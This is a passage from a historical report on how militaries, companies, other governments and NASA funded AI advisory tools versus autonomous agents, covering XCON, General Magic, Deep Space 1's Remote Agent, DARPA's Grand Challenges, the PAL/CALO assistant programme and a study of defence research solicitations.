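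The Pilot's Associate is the most informative case because it shows that a tool is easier to build than an agent mainly when its user has time to check it. It failed even though it was mainly a tool that left most decisions to the pilot, relied on the same kind of software as the Pearl Harbor planner, and had a keen military user and companies willing to pay half the cost. The main difference from Pearl Harbor was how quickly the user needed an answer. A naval officer could wait 90 minutes for a plan and then spend another hour correcting it. A pilot under attack could do neither, so the advice had to be almost as fast and reliable as an autonomous system's decisions.

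Users had more influence over which projects survived. The land vehicle met its targets in its main demonstrations and was improving when DARPA ended its development, and the project might have continued if the Army had been interested. In 1985 the Army had agreed to share the cost of the battle planner that Schwartz later spared, which was meant to cut the time needed to prepare a corps's battle plan from three days to two hours. The Army therefore helped pay for a tool but ignored an agent, perhaps because it preferred to keep decisions with officers. Fikes and Garvey write that military planners may distrust a fully automatic plan unless they have helped to make it, and that they care about who is responsible. But the planner also solved a problem the Army already had, whereas the Army had no job for the vehicle.

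The case for management rests largely on the Pearl Harbor test bed, which was a very good idea but easier to apply to a tool. A program that only gives advice can run on live data beside the people doing the work, and they can ignore it when it is wrong. Engineers can test a vehicle's vision in the same way, with a person at the wheel, but they must let it drive to test whether it can. DARPA's management did make some things worse by starting the applications before the research they needed, crowding the land vehicle's schedule with demonstrations and changing the Pilot's Associate's purpose halfway through. Better management might have produced more useful research from both projects, though probably not a working robot scout or a reliable electronic co-pilot by 1993.

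None of this suggests that DARPA itself wanted tools more than agents. In 1986 it began a "smart weapons" project to develop autonomous aircraft and bombs that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines, much as the critics of 1983 had feared. Schwartz cut funding for the expert systems that most of the tools depended on and gave more money to a self-driving van.

### Did the land vehicle pull vision research forward?

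The land vehicle was the hardest test of Cooper's belief in technology pull, and Roland and Shiman think the pull failed. In their view, Martin's engineers avoided new methods because they feared public embarrassment, and the project used up money that could have gone directly to research.

Gilliam takes a more favourable view of the same history. He grants that DARPA spent a lot of money badly while Martin was in charge, but argues that the vehicle may have done more to shape later research than the other two applications combined. DARPA's yearly spending on computer vision rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million once Strategic Computing began. The attempt to drive outdoors exposed weaknesses that researchers might have missed in the laboratory. When Martin's approach stalled, DARPA shifted its support to Carnegie Mellon fairly quickly.

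Both accounts fit the evidence if we separate the goal of autonomous driving from the schedule of demonstrations. The goal brought in money and gave researchers a common problem that they could not solve with tidy laboratory images. The schedule rewarded Martin for avoiding that problem wherever it could. Carnegie Mellon pursued the goal without the schedule and produced ALVINN. Even so, Gilliam admits that the outcome depended heavily on one unusual university, whose engineers and computer scientists were building robot vehicles together before Strategic Computing funded them.

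## What companies, other governments and NASA paid for, 1980–1999

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose from hundreds of optional parts. Most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the factory. The checking held up production, and Digital had tried and failed several times to automate it with ordinary programs.

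In 1978 Sam Fuller, a computer scientist who was moving from Carnegie Mellon University to Digital, suggested an expert system. The manager in charge of the problem would not fund one without evidence that it would work, so John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon offered to build a prototype first. The prototype took about three months' work and persuaded Digital to fund the rest. McDermott called the program R1, and Digital renamed it XCON. DARPA contributed indirectly, having sponsored the research behind OPS, the programming language McDermott used to write the rules.

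### How XCON configured a computer

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a possible diagnosis. XCON worked forwards, from the parts on the order towards a complete machine, and it took the job in stages. At each stage it repeated three steps:

1. It compared its rules with the current state of the configuration.
2. If several rules applied, it preferred the one that took the most facts into account.
3. It carried out that rule's action, such as placing a circuit board or adding a missing cable, which changed the state and made other rules apply.

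The program moved on when no rule for that stage still applied. McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives a rule for a board that connects terminals. Roughly, the program should check for panel space if it is placing boards, this board is next, the board has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots.

XCON took about 1,000 steps to process a typical order, with an average of three possible paths at each step. By Lighthill's formula, that makes 3<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences, far too many to search. XCON hardly searched, because its rules contained enough knowledge to pick a correct step every time, so it never had to go back.

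### A quarter of the orders wrong

In the autumn of 1979 six specialists checked XCON's work on Digital's 50 latest orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the technical editors normally worked out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980, and many people there expected it would soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right.

From May to December, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, and two of these were not XCON's fault: mistakes in typing in the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If the other three-fifths were genuine, XCON was getting roughly a quarter of orders wrong:

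0.6 × 40 per cent = 24 per cent

Digital could tolerate this because a technical editor, now known as the program's "supervisor", examined the diagrams before anyone built the machine.

People at the factory also thought that XCON did too much. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the program added whatever was missing, which McDermott had considered one of the main reasons for building it. But the factory preferred to let customers decide what to add, so it assembled what it could and asked them about the rest. At a manager's request, McDermott and Digital's engineers made XCON configure incomplete orders a second time without the additions.

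By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The same page puts Digital's savings at $25 million a year, which must be an estimate because it depends on how many editors Digital would otherwise have hired and how many mistakes they would have made.

### The cost of keeping the rules up to date

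| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of OPS |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's American assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covered every VAX-11 computer made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

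Digital kept bringing out new parts, and each could require new rules. In 1980 it created a group of 12 people, most with no background in AI, to maintain the program. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from Digital, describes maintenance as probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) reports that XCON still performed well but was becoming harder and harder to change. Changing half of its 6,200 rules a year meant changing about 60 a week, and a new rule could interfere with old ones. Digital designed another language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it.

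### Why companies bought advisers and then gave many up

Other companies wanted expert systems like Digital's because they could handle jobs that ordinary programming could not. According to the National Research Council, employers also hoped to preserve the knowledge of skilled staff who were retiring or losing their jobs. Small systems were cheap. An executive at the chemicals company Du Pont said that its 70 systems had returned seven times their cost on average, and that a typical one took a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. These reports probably overstate the technology's benefits, because companies publish their successes more readily than their failures.

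The way companies funded this work also favoured modest advisory systems. One of Digital's expert-system groups received two years of funding and then had to support itself by working for other departments. Polit writes that this led to short projects with quick results, rather than longer development that could have served many applications. Heilmeier had put similar pressure on DARPA's researchers by looking for paying users.

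Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on commercial expert systems from a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Most of the failed systems had met their technical and economic goals. They fell out of use because users did not accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the change from building to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted.

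Gill classes these as managerial problems, but some had a technical cause. McCarthy had called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. A company could keep using an ordinary payroll program for years after losing the one employee who understood its rules, but an expert system would soon be out of date.

Gill notes that the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. But it survived. The National Research Council repeats an estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use by the late 1990s, when North American sales were about $250 million a year. Companies that dropped expert systems mostly went back to conventional software and staff, and did not replace the systems with agents.

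### Japan, Britain and an American consortium

Meanwhile, governments and groups of companies were paying for research on a larger scale. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Britain followed in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which a committee chaired by John Alvey of British Telecom had proposed. In the United States, a group of computer and electronics companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, to do research they could all use.

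| Programme | Approximate budget | Stated aim | Tools or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Just over ¥50 billion in ten years, from the government | Parallel computers that reason from stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language | Mainly tools |
| Alvey | £350 million in five years, £200 million of it from the government | Stronger British research in chips, software, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interfaces | Mostly open, with some advisory demonstrators |
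| MCC | $65 million a year in the mid-1980s, from member companies | Shared advances in chip design, software, computer architecture and AI | Open |

The Japanese plan came closest to an explicit request for tools. Its translation system was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and translate with 90 per cent accuracy, with people handling the rest. Its expert systems were to answer questions for professionals. The project's researchers built a logic-based programming language and parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but by 1992 ordinary computers had improved so much that few companies wanted the special machines.

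The ministry was also willing to fund machines that acted. In 1983 it began a separate project on robots to work in nuclear plants, on the seabed and at disaster sites, where it was dangerous to send people.

Alvey paid companies half the cost of joint research and universities the whole cost. One of its large demonstration projects explored programs to advise officials and claimants on social security rules. But Alvey money also helped revive robotics at Edinburgh, ten years after Lighthill's report.

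Cyc, MCC's best-known AI project, was an attempt to overcome brittleness. Douglas Lenat began it there in 1984 to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked, in millions of statements, for example that people who die stay dead. Lenat often pointed out that a medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Common sense would help both advisers and agents, so the member companies did not have to decide which they wanted. Cyc became a separate company in the mid-1990s, with its knowledge base still unfinished.

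All three civilian programmes mostly practised technology push, as Kahn had wanted DARPA to do, and left the products to industry. Strategic Computing was the only one of the four programmes to make a self-driving vehicle a central goal, and the only one whose main customers were armed forces. The civilian funders usually gave tools as examples. Their worry about foreign competition in computers, and the fact that computer buyers worked mainly in offices, laboratories and factories, are enough to explain this.

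### General Magic sells software that runs errands

In the 1990s some companies invested in agents for consumers. Three Apple employees set up General Magic as a separate company in 1990, and Apple, Sony, Motorola, AT&T and other large firms invested in it. It developed software for handheld communicators and a programming language called Telescript, in which an agent was a program that could move from one computer to another.

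If a traveller wanted a cheap flight, their handheld device would send an agent over the telephone network to a computer hosting an electronic marketplace. The agent would compare offers, buy a ticket if allowed, and either return with the result or send it in a message. The traveller could switch the device off in the meantime, which mattered when connections were slow and expensive. Every agent carried a permit that limited its lifetime, size and computing use, so a faulty one could not run forever at its owner's expense.

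Sony began selling a communicator in 1994, and AT&T opened a network for the agents. General Magic raised $96 million when it went public in February 1995, before it had much revenue. But the devices sold poorly, and an agent was useful only where merchants had set up places for it to visit. Merchants soon put their goods on the World Wide Web instead, where anyone with a browser could see them. AT&T closed its network in 1996. General Magic turned to a telephone service that read out email and calendars, and went out of business in 2002.

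These investors had deliberately chosen agents years before the software could do much on its own. The company's failure is weak evidence about whether people wanted agents, because few people could ever use one for anything worthwhile.

### Shneiderman and Maes debate who should be in control

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated software agents at conferences in January and March 1997. Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at things on a screen, see the effect at once and can easily undo it. Maes defended agents, by which she meant programs that learn a user's habits and interests, take the initiative, keep running while the user does something else, and adapt as the user changes. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out both positions.

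Shneiderman argued that people are extremely good at seeing patterns if software shows them enough. He had helped plot the cases of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age against the number of days until a decision on treatment. Unexpected lines appeared, which his team at first took for a bug. They were groups of young people arrested in drug raids on the same day and dealt with together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

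His deeper concern was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer. He thought people who understand and control a system will accept responsibility for what they do with it.

Maes replied that the computers of the 1970s held a limited number of files, all where the user had put them. The web, she said, was vast, disorganised and constantly changing. Its users were often untrained and had more and more to keep track of, so at some point they would have to delegate. She added that she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface, because she did not want to spend her time that way.

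Her laboratory's Kasbah system let a student delegate the sale of a second-hand CD to an agent. The student could tell the agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before cutting the price. The agent then bargained with other people's agents. The laboratory had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing to offer it to 15,000 at MIT.

When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she had deliberately avoided such work because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. She chose tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, would do little harm. Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. Both answers fit the trouble Lockheed had with the Pilot's Associate.

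By the end they agreed on a good deal:

- Users must be able to understand what an agent does and take back control.
- Agents work best alongside a good direct interface, which people still need for their own searches.
- Cartoon characters are usually a mistake.
- Software can adapt behind the scenes as long as its visible behaviour stays predictable.

Microsoft soon gave millions of Office users a cartoon character, an animated paper clip called Clippy. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) cites it as an agent that frustrated users by being overzealous.

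They still disagreed about responsibility. Maes thought people should be responsible for their agents, but saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software. She had been more concerned two years earlier. In a 1995 interview, quoted by Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she expected disputes over agents that bought things their owners did not want, though she was "convinced we won't be able to live without them".

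The debate also shows that the practical gap was small. Maes's most successful product, the Firefly website, recommended films and music and left the choice to the user. Shneiderman praised it and joked that he could not find any agents on it. By this report's definitions, Firefly was mostly a tool, while Kasbah was an agent.

### NASA gives software control of a spacecraft

Shneiderman and Maes were both thinking of a user at a screen who could step in at any moment. NASA could not count on that. In May 1999 its Deep Space 1 probe was more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, and radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second:

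96,000,000 ÷ 300,000 = 320 seconds

A fault report took over five minutes to arrive, and an immediate reply took just as long. Engineers usually dealt with this delay by sending a detailed list of timed commands in advance. If something unexpected happened, the spacecraft would shut down nonessential equipment and wait for help, perhaps losing days of scientific work.

That method also needed a large staff on the ground. NASA was planning more missions on a reduced budget, so it created the New Millennium programme to test technologies that would make them possible. The programme paid for Deep Space 1, and one of the technologies it tested was Remote Agent, software developed by NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Remote Agent's manager, Doug Bernard, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that it would allow missions once considered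 too elaborate, costly or dependent on controllers on Earth.

### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Remote Agent had three main parts, whose roles can be illustrated with an imaginary order to photograph an asteroid and then resume thrusting with the ion engine.

The planner turned these goals into a schedule, using a model of what each activity required. The spacecraft had to turn to point the camera at the asteroid, the turn took time and power, and the engine had to be off while the camera was working. The planner arranged the activities to meet all these conditions but left some exact times open.

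The executive carried out the schedule. It broke tasks such as "take the photograph" into commands, sent them to the equipment and checked that each had worked before going on. Because the times were flexible, a slow turn did not disrupt the rest of the schedule.

The diagnosis program, called Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's sensor readings with a model of how its parts behaved when they worked and when they failed. If a sensor indicated that the camera was off but the camera was still drawing power and sending data, the most likely explanation was a bad sensor. Livingstone would then recommend the least demanding repair that fitted the diagnosis. If no repair worked, the executive made the spacecraft safe and had the planner make a new schedule that did not use the broken part.

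Shakey had divided the work between STRIPS and PLANEX in a similar way, but it could not diagnose its own equipment like this.

### The test and the bug

According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the team wanted to show that the software could accept goals instead of detailed commands, carry out its own plans, diagnose and repair faults, and make a new plan when a repair was impossible.

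Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, ran it for most of a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that engineers noticed a problem at 7 the next morning, when the program failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. The part of the program that issued commands had stopped.

The cause was a timing error between parts of the program that ran at the same time, which ordinary testing on the ground had missed. One part checked whether anything had changed and, if not, waited for a signal. If the change happened in the tiny gap between the check and the wait, the signal came too early and had no effect. Two parts could then wait for each other indefinitely, which programmers call a deadlock. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a tool that checked the possible orders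 of events to find the same kind of error elsewhere in Remote Agent.

Remote Agent could diagnose a faulty sensor but not a fault in its own software, so the engineers stopped the experiment and prepared a shorter one for Friday 21 May, in which they simulated three faults. The program reactivated a failed electronics unit, detected that a sensor was misreporting the state of the device it monitored, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reported that the only activity missing from the second run was thrusting with the ion engine. JPL said the two runs together met all the experiment's objectives.

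### What later missions adopted

The designers meant Remote Agent to run the whole Deep Space 1 mission, but NASA reduced it to an experiment in 1997, when development was behind schedule. Deep Space 1 went back to conventional software after the experiment, and no later mission used Remote Agent as its main controller.

After the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in 2004, controllers prepared each day's work with MAPGEN, a program whose planner was developed from Remote Agent's. MAPGEN ran on Earth, where it proposed schedules and checked them for conflicts. People decided what the rovers would do and approved the final plan. NASA had turned part of an agent into a tool, much as SRI had planned in 1972 to do with Shakey's technology.

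Technical difficulty does not fully explain this, because the planner had worked in space. Signal delay was a weaker argument for an agent than it seems, since controllers who send a rover instructions once a day have hours to check them. Mission managers would also be risking a spacecraft worth hundreds of millions of dollars to save a few salaries, and the deadlock had shown that testing could miss serious errors.

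NASA was bolder with Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in 2000 for a mission of about a year. In 2003, after that mission was complete, engineers began letting a different onboard planner choose some of the satellite's observations. If the software detected an erupting volcano or a flood in an image, it could schedule another observation without human approval. The software became part of normal operations, saved more than $1 million a year by NASA's estimate, and stayed in use until the satellite retired in 2017. NASA accepted an agent there because it cut the running costs of a spacecraft that had already completed its mission. Communication delay had little to do with the decision, since signals reached the satellite in a fraction of a second.

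## Defence money for assistants, robot vehicles and AI agents, 2001–2026

The U.S. Congress's defence authorization act for fiscal 2001 (*Public Law 106-398*), which became law in October 2000, set a goal for the armed forces that a third of aircraft meant for strikes deep in enemy territory would be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The act also reserved $100 million of DARPA's budget for joint programmes with the services to demonstrate such machines.

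Both one-third goals were narrower than they sound. The deep-strike fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010 plus at least 30 new uncrewed aircraft. The ground goal covered only vehicles the Army would buy through the Future Combat System programme.

Congress wanted "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and its definition accepted autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled systems, so it did not require autonomy either. A truck that a soldier steered by radio from a bunker would have counted in full, even though the soldier made every decision. Remote control and autonomy both protect soldiers by taking the crew out of the vehicle.

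The Army missed the ground goal by a wide margin. Its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found uncrewed ground vehicles useful for particular jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs.

DARPA went further than the law required. In 2003 it decided to speed up work on autonomous ground vehicles by using a new power to award cash prizes, and it cited the one-third goal when explaining this choice to Congress (DARPA, 2006). Congress had asked for vehicles without crews, but the contest rules banned remote driving and required "fully autonomous behavior" from start to finish. These rules are better evidence of steering than the law because DARPA used them to request agents before any team had built one.

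### Two races across the desert

In DARPA's Grand Challenge competition, vehicles had to cross rough desert in under ten hours, and the fastest to do so would win the whole prize.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles that started | 15 | 23 |
| Course | 142 miles (229 km) | 132 miles (212 km) |
| Vehicles that finished | None | Five, four of them within ten hours |
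| Best result | About 7 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes |

In DARPA's 2004 race for robot vehicles, one vehicle crashed into a fence, another reversed when it reached some sagebrush, and several never moved. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle got furthest but took a hairpin turn too fast. DARPA (2014) recalls that it announced a second race the next day. In that race, nineteen months later, all but one of the starters got further than Carnegie Mellon's vehicle had in 2004. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 miles an hour (31 km/h).

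The task was narrower than the one DARPA had set for the Autonomous Land Vehicle in 1983, because the cars did not have to plan their own route. Two hours before the 2005 race, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points marking out a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, with a speed limit for each stretch. The cars did not have to handle moving traffic either, because officials paused a slower car whenever a faster one needed to pass. The cars still had to find the drivable ground within the corridor and avoid obstacles at speed, for hours, without human help.

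### What changed in nineteen months

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that Stanford therefore bought a good car and concentrated on its software. The car was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders, a camera and radar on its roof. Three of the six computers in its boot did all the driving.

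The lasers pointed downwards and measured the height of the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby measurements differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. This simple test often failed, because the car pitched and rolled and never knew its own tilt exactly. An error of half a degree changes the apparent height of ground 30 metres away by:

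30 × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.26 metres

That is well over the threshold, so a bump could make the software detect a wall across the road where there was none. In the team's test data, the software classed 12.6 per cent of drivable ground as obstacles. Equipment that could measure the tilt accurately enough would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The team noticed that two height measurements taken at almost the same moment had the same error, so the difference between them was reliable. The error could drift more as the time between measurements grew. Stanley's software therefore treated the error as a bell curve whose variance grew in proportion to that time. When the gap was four times as long, the typical error doubled, and the software allowed for this before it classified anything as an obstacle.

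This method had several settings that nobody knew how to choose, such as how fast the error grew. To find them, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then changed one setting at a time, kept each change that improved its match with the labels, and tried smaller and smaller changes until nothing helped. The labels were crude, since much of the ground beside the track was also flat, but tuning to them cut false obstacles from 12.6 per cent of drivable ground to 0.002 per cent. The idea of learning from a human driver came from Pomerleau's work on NavLab.

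Speed was the other problem. The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles an hour. The team thought it would need 35 to finish in time, and at that speed the car covers 22 metres in 1.4 seconds. A camera could see much further but could not measure height, so Stanley used the lasers to teach it:

1. The lasers found a patch of flat ground 10 to 20 metres ahead.
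2. The software located that patch in the camera image and recorded its colours.
3. It searched the rest of the image for connected ground of similar colours, often as far as 70 metres away.
4. If it could not find a clear path for at least 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour, at which the lasers alone were sufficient.

The software kept updating the colours as Stanley drove, and in one test it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. The University of Maryland's road-following programs of the 1980s could not adapt in this way. Stanley still steered with its lasers and used the camera to control its speed, because a change of colour might only mean a different kind of safe ground.

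Machine learning was only part of the explanation. Carnegie Mellon's two cars also finished, the faster one only 11 minutes behind Stanley. Each carried a laser scanner on a stabilised mount, which reduced the effect of vibration. Stanford had also driven Stanley for many hundreds of miles before the race. All the teams had satellite positioning and far better computers than Martin Marietta's engineers had in the 1980s.

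The prize had a clear advantage over the demonstrations that had distorted the land vehicle project, because DARPA did not have to choose a contractor and then defend it. When all 15 vehicles failed in 2004, the agency kept its million dollars and tried again with a much larger field. The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the prize, less than it had spent on the land vehicle. This does not show that prizes are cheaper, because DARPA had paid Martin Marietta to build a vehicle, while the racing teams could not charge their expenses to government contracts and depended on volunteers and sponsors such as Volkswagen and Intel.

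### Who took over the robot cars

In 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge, where driverless cars had to drive in traffic. Six teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon won $2 million.

The Army gained some useful technology. Oshkosh Truck, whose huge TerraMax finished fifth in 2005, adapted its system to a military supply truck and demonstrated it to the Army in January 2006. But Google turned out to be the most important user of the technology. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, recalls in *DARPA’s Impact on AI* that Google's co-founder Larry Page was in the crowd at the 2005 race. A few years later Page persuaded him to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Most of Thrun's early team were veterans of the challenges.

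Thrun adds that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. He won its prize, so he is hardly neutral, and vehicles such as NavLab had driven long distances on public roads ten years earlier. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that DARPA brought together the people Google later hired and publicly showed investors that the problem was solvable. The agency had wanted autonomous vehicles for military use, but the work led to civilian self-driving cars.

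### An assistant that learns

While the racing teams were at work, DARPA was paying for a new kind of office assistant. DARPA (2003) announced the first contracts in July 2003 for a five-year programme soon known as the Personalized Assistant that Learns, or PAL. SRI, the institute that had built Shakey, received $22 million for the first phase, and Carnegie Mellon received $7 million. An SRI web page on CALO, SRI's part of PAL, gives a five-year cost of $150 million. This figure probably covers all of PAL, though the wording could mean SRI's part alone.

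The military purpose was to help commanders and their staff. DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* explains that command centres needed hundreds of people to support a few decision-makers. Good software assistants might allow smaller centres that were easier to move and harder to hit. DARPA presented PAL as its first broad programme of this kind since Strategic Computing. It hoped to overcome the brittleness of expert systems such as XCON with assistants that learned from their users and so might keep themselves up to date.

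SRI named its system CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, after a Latin word for a soldier's servant. It managed email, tasks, calendars and meetings. Before a meeting, it collected the documents and messages the user would need. During the meeting, it could transcribe the discussion and note who had promised to do what. It could also draft a whole presentation or suggest the next slide.

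CALO learned in several ways. It could observe how its user handled email, and could predict how urgent a message was and who should receive a copy. The user could also tell it how to do a task, or demonstrate it. In learning by demonstration, a person performs a task once while the software records the steps and then works out which details should change the next time. Suppose that every morning an officer collects the previous day's reports of roadside bombs, plots them on a map and sends the map to three colleagues. The software must learn that the date changes every day while the colleagues stay the same. Shakey had reused its plans in much the same way, but it had made those plans itself.

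DARPA tested the learning separately from the rest of the system. Each year the assistants had to pass a test of how much a week of learning improved their performance, and a team that failed could lose its funding. This stopped researchers from programming in the right answers. *RADAR*, a paper on the programme's other assistant, reports a similar comparison. People who used RADAR with its learning switched on handled a large volume of email better than people who used it without learning, people with ordinary office software and even people with a human assistant.

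Both systems were mainly tools, but they could do some routine jobs themselves, such as booking rooms, where mistakes were easy to correct.

### From CALO to the Army and the iPhone

David Gunning, who managed PAL at DARPA, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the Army, Navy and Air Force would all get assistants based on PAL. The Army's version, which is the best documented, became part of Command Post of the Future, a system that let commanders and their staff share maps and plans on screen.

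That system had itself begun as a DARPA research project in the 1990s. Its designers had planned to include automated reasoning, speech and gestures, but most of the ambitious AI was dropped as they developed the system with military users, who tried each version. The Army took over a simpler tool for displaying and sharing information. By 2012 it was standard equipment in almost every unit, with thousands of systems in use, according to *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012).

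CALO's learning by demonstration was added to it in the summer of 2010. In an earlier paper, Myers and colleagues report that the feature reduced workloads by automating repetitive jobs. Units also began to produce their reports in the same way, which nobody had planned, because officers could use procedures that another officer had taught the software. These are the developers' own findings, but the Army's decision to distribute the software widely supports them.

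SRI turned a lighter version of CALO into a phone assistant, Siri, and set up a separate company for it in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone 4S the next year. Siri answered questions and did small jobs such as setting reminders, but it had little of CALO's ability to learn, which had been the point of DARPA's programme. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* lists several other products from the research, including a calendar, a travel guide and a news service.

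### One agency, two aims

DARPA started the Grand Challenges and PAL in the same year, under its director Tony Tether, and neither replaced the other. *DARPA's Impact on AI*, whose lead author ran the office responsible for PAL, describes vehicles and assistants as two ways to make many separate AI abilities work together.

The sums do not show whether DARPA valued assistants or robot vehicles more. PAL's $150 million paid the salaries of hundreds of researchers for five years. The $9.8 million for the 2005 race paid for an event and a prize, and others paid for the cars. The $100 million that Congress reserved in 2000 covered both aircraft and ground vehicles, and some of it could be spent on remote control.

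The jobs DARPA wanted done explain its choice between tools and agents better than any preference for one or the other. The agency wanted to reduce the number of people in danger. Supply convoys needed drivers, so it asked for a vehicle that could drive itself. For command centres, where hundreds of staff help a few people make decisions, it asked for software that could do some of the staff's work and leave the decisions to those few people.

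### What 7,187 funding documents show

Most defence research gets much less publicity than a desert race. The department publishes solicitations that describe the research it hopes to fund and invite proposals. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman examined those published between late 2007 and late 2023. Suchman had helped write the best-known critique of Strategic Computing nearly forty years earlier.

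The researchers started with 46,175 solicitations from the federal government's grants website. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense, and keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents. They used software to search the text, sort it into 40 topics and match solicitations that reappeared from year to year under nearly the same title. They then closely read a selection that included three series the department classes as basic research, and documents from a search for "AI" in DARPA's calls, which returned 101 results.

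Defence funders sometimes attach applied aims to basic research. A 2024 call for university fellowships invited "blue sky" work with no specific application, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Another "basic" programme covered research for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Researchers who want the money therefore have a reason to think about military uses from the start.

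The study also identifies a pattern it calls "one small problem". In a solicitation, the funder praises a technique, names a weakness that matters in war and asks for research to remove it. In a 2021 call, for instance, the funder praised reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. A technique's successes and shortcomings thus both become reasons for more funding.

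Officials quickly changed their opinion of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. In some solicitations from 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and in several they refused to accept proposals that used it. From about 2020 they increasingly treated its spread as inevitable, although they still listed many of the same faults.

DARPA's calls covered both tools and agents, sometimes in one project. For its Mind's Eye programme of 2010, DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could recognise actions, such as a person leaving a building, and alert a soldier by text message. The camera would only inform people, but DARPA wanted to mount it on uncrewed vehicles. A 2022 call for software to analyse images and video gave a larger role to the human analyst, who would teach the machine new concepts as they worked together. In another call that year, DARPA wrote that "high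 levels of autonomy remain elusive" and sought more trustworthy autonomous systems for surveillance, logistics, planning and command.

DARPA often described such work as "human-machine teaming". *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* argues that the phrase reassures people about human control while justifying more automation, because a machine must be fairly autonomous to be a teammate. This is a persuasive criticism of the phrase, which could describe either CALO or an armed drone, but it does not show that every project under that name moved decisions from people to machines.

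### What solicitations can and cannot prove

A solicitation is good evidence of what a funder asked for, but it does not show who applied, which proposals won, how much money they received or what the researchers built. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the resulting contracts would add to theirs. They present their examples as indicative and did not count how many calls were for tools and how many were for agents. Secret programmes do not appear on a public website, and work on weapons is more likely to be secret than work on email assistants.

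The direction of influence is uncertain too. New techniques tended to appear in solicitations shortly after they became popular among academics, which suggests officials followed researchers at least as much as they led them. The study's term for this relationship is "mutual enlistment". The department may have had more influence over the uses of AI than over its methods.

University research also gets only a small share of defence money. In 2022 basic and applied research together received less than a tenth of the department's research and development budget, and most of the rest went on prototypes and on improving systems already in service.

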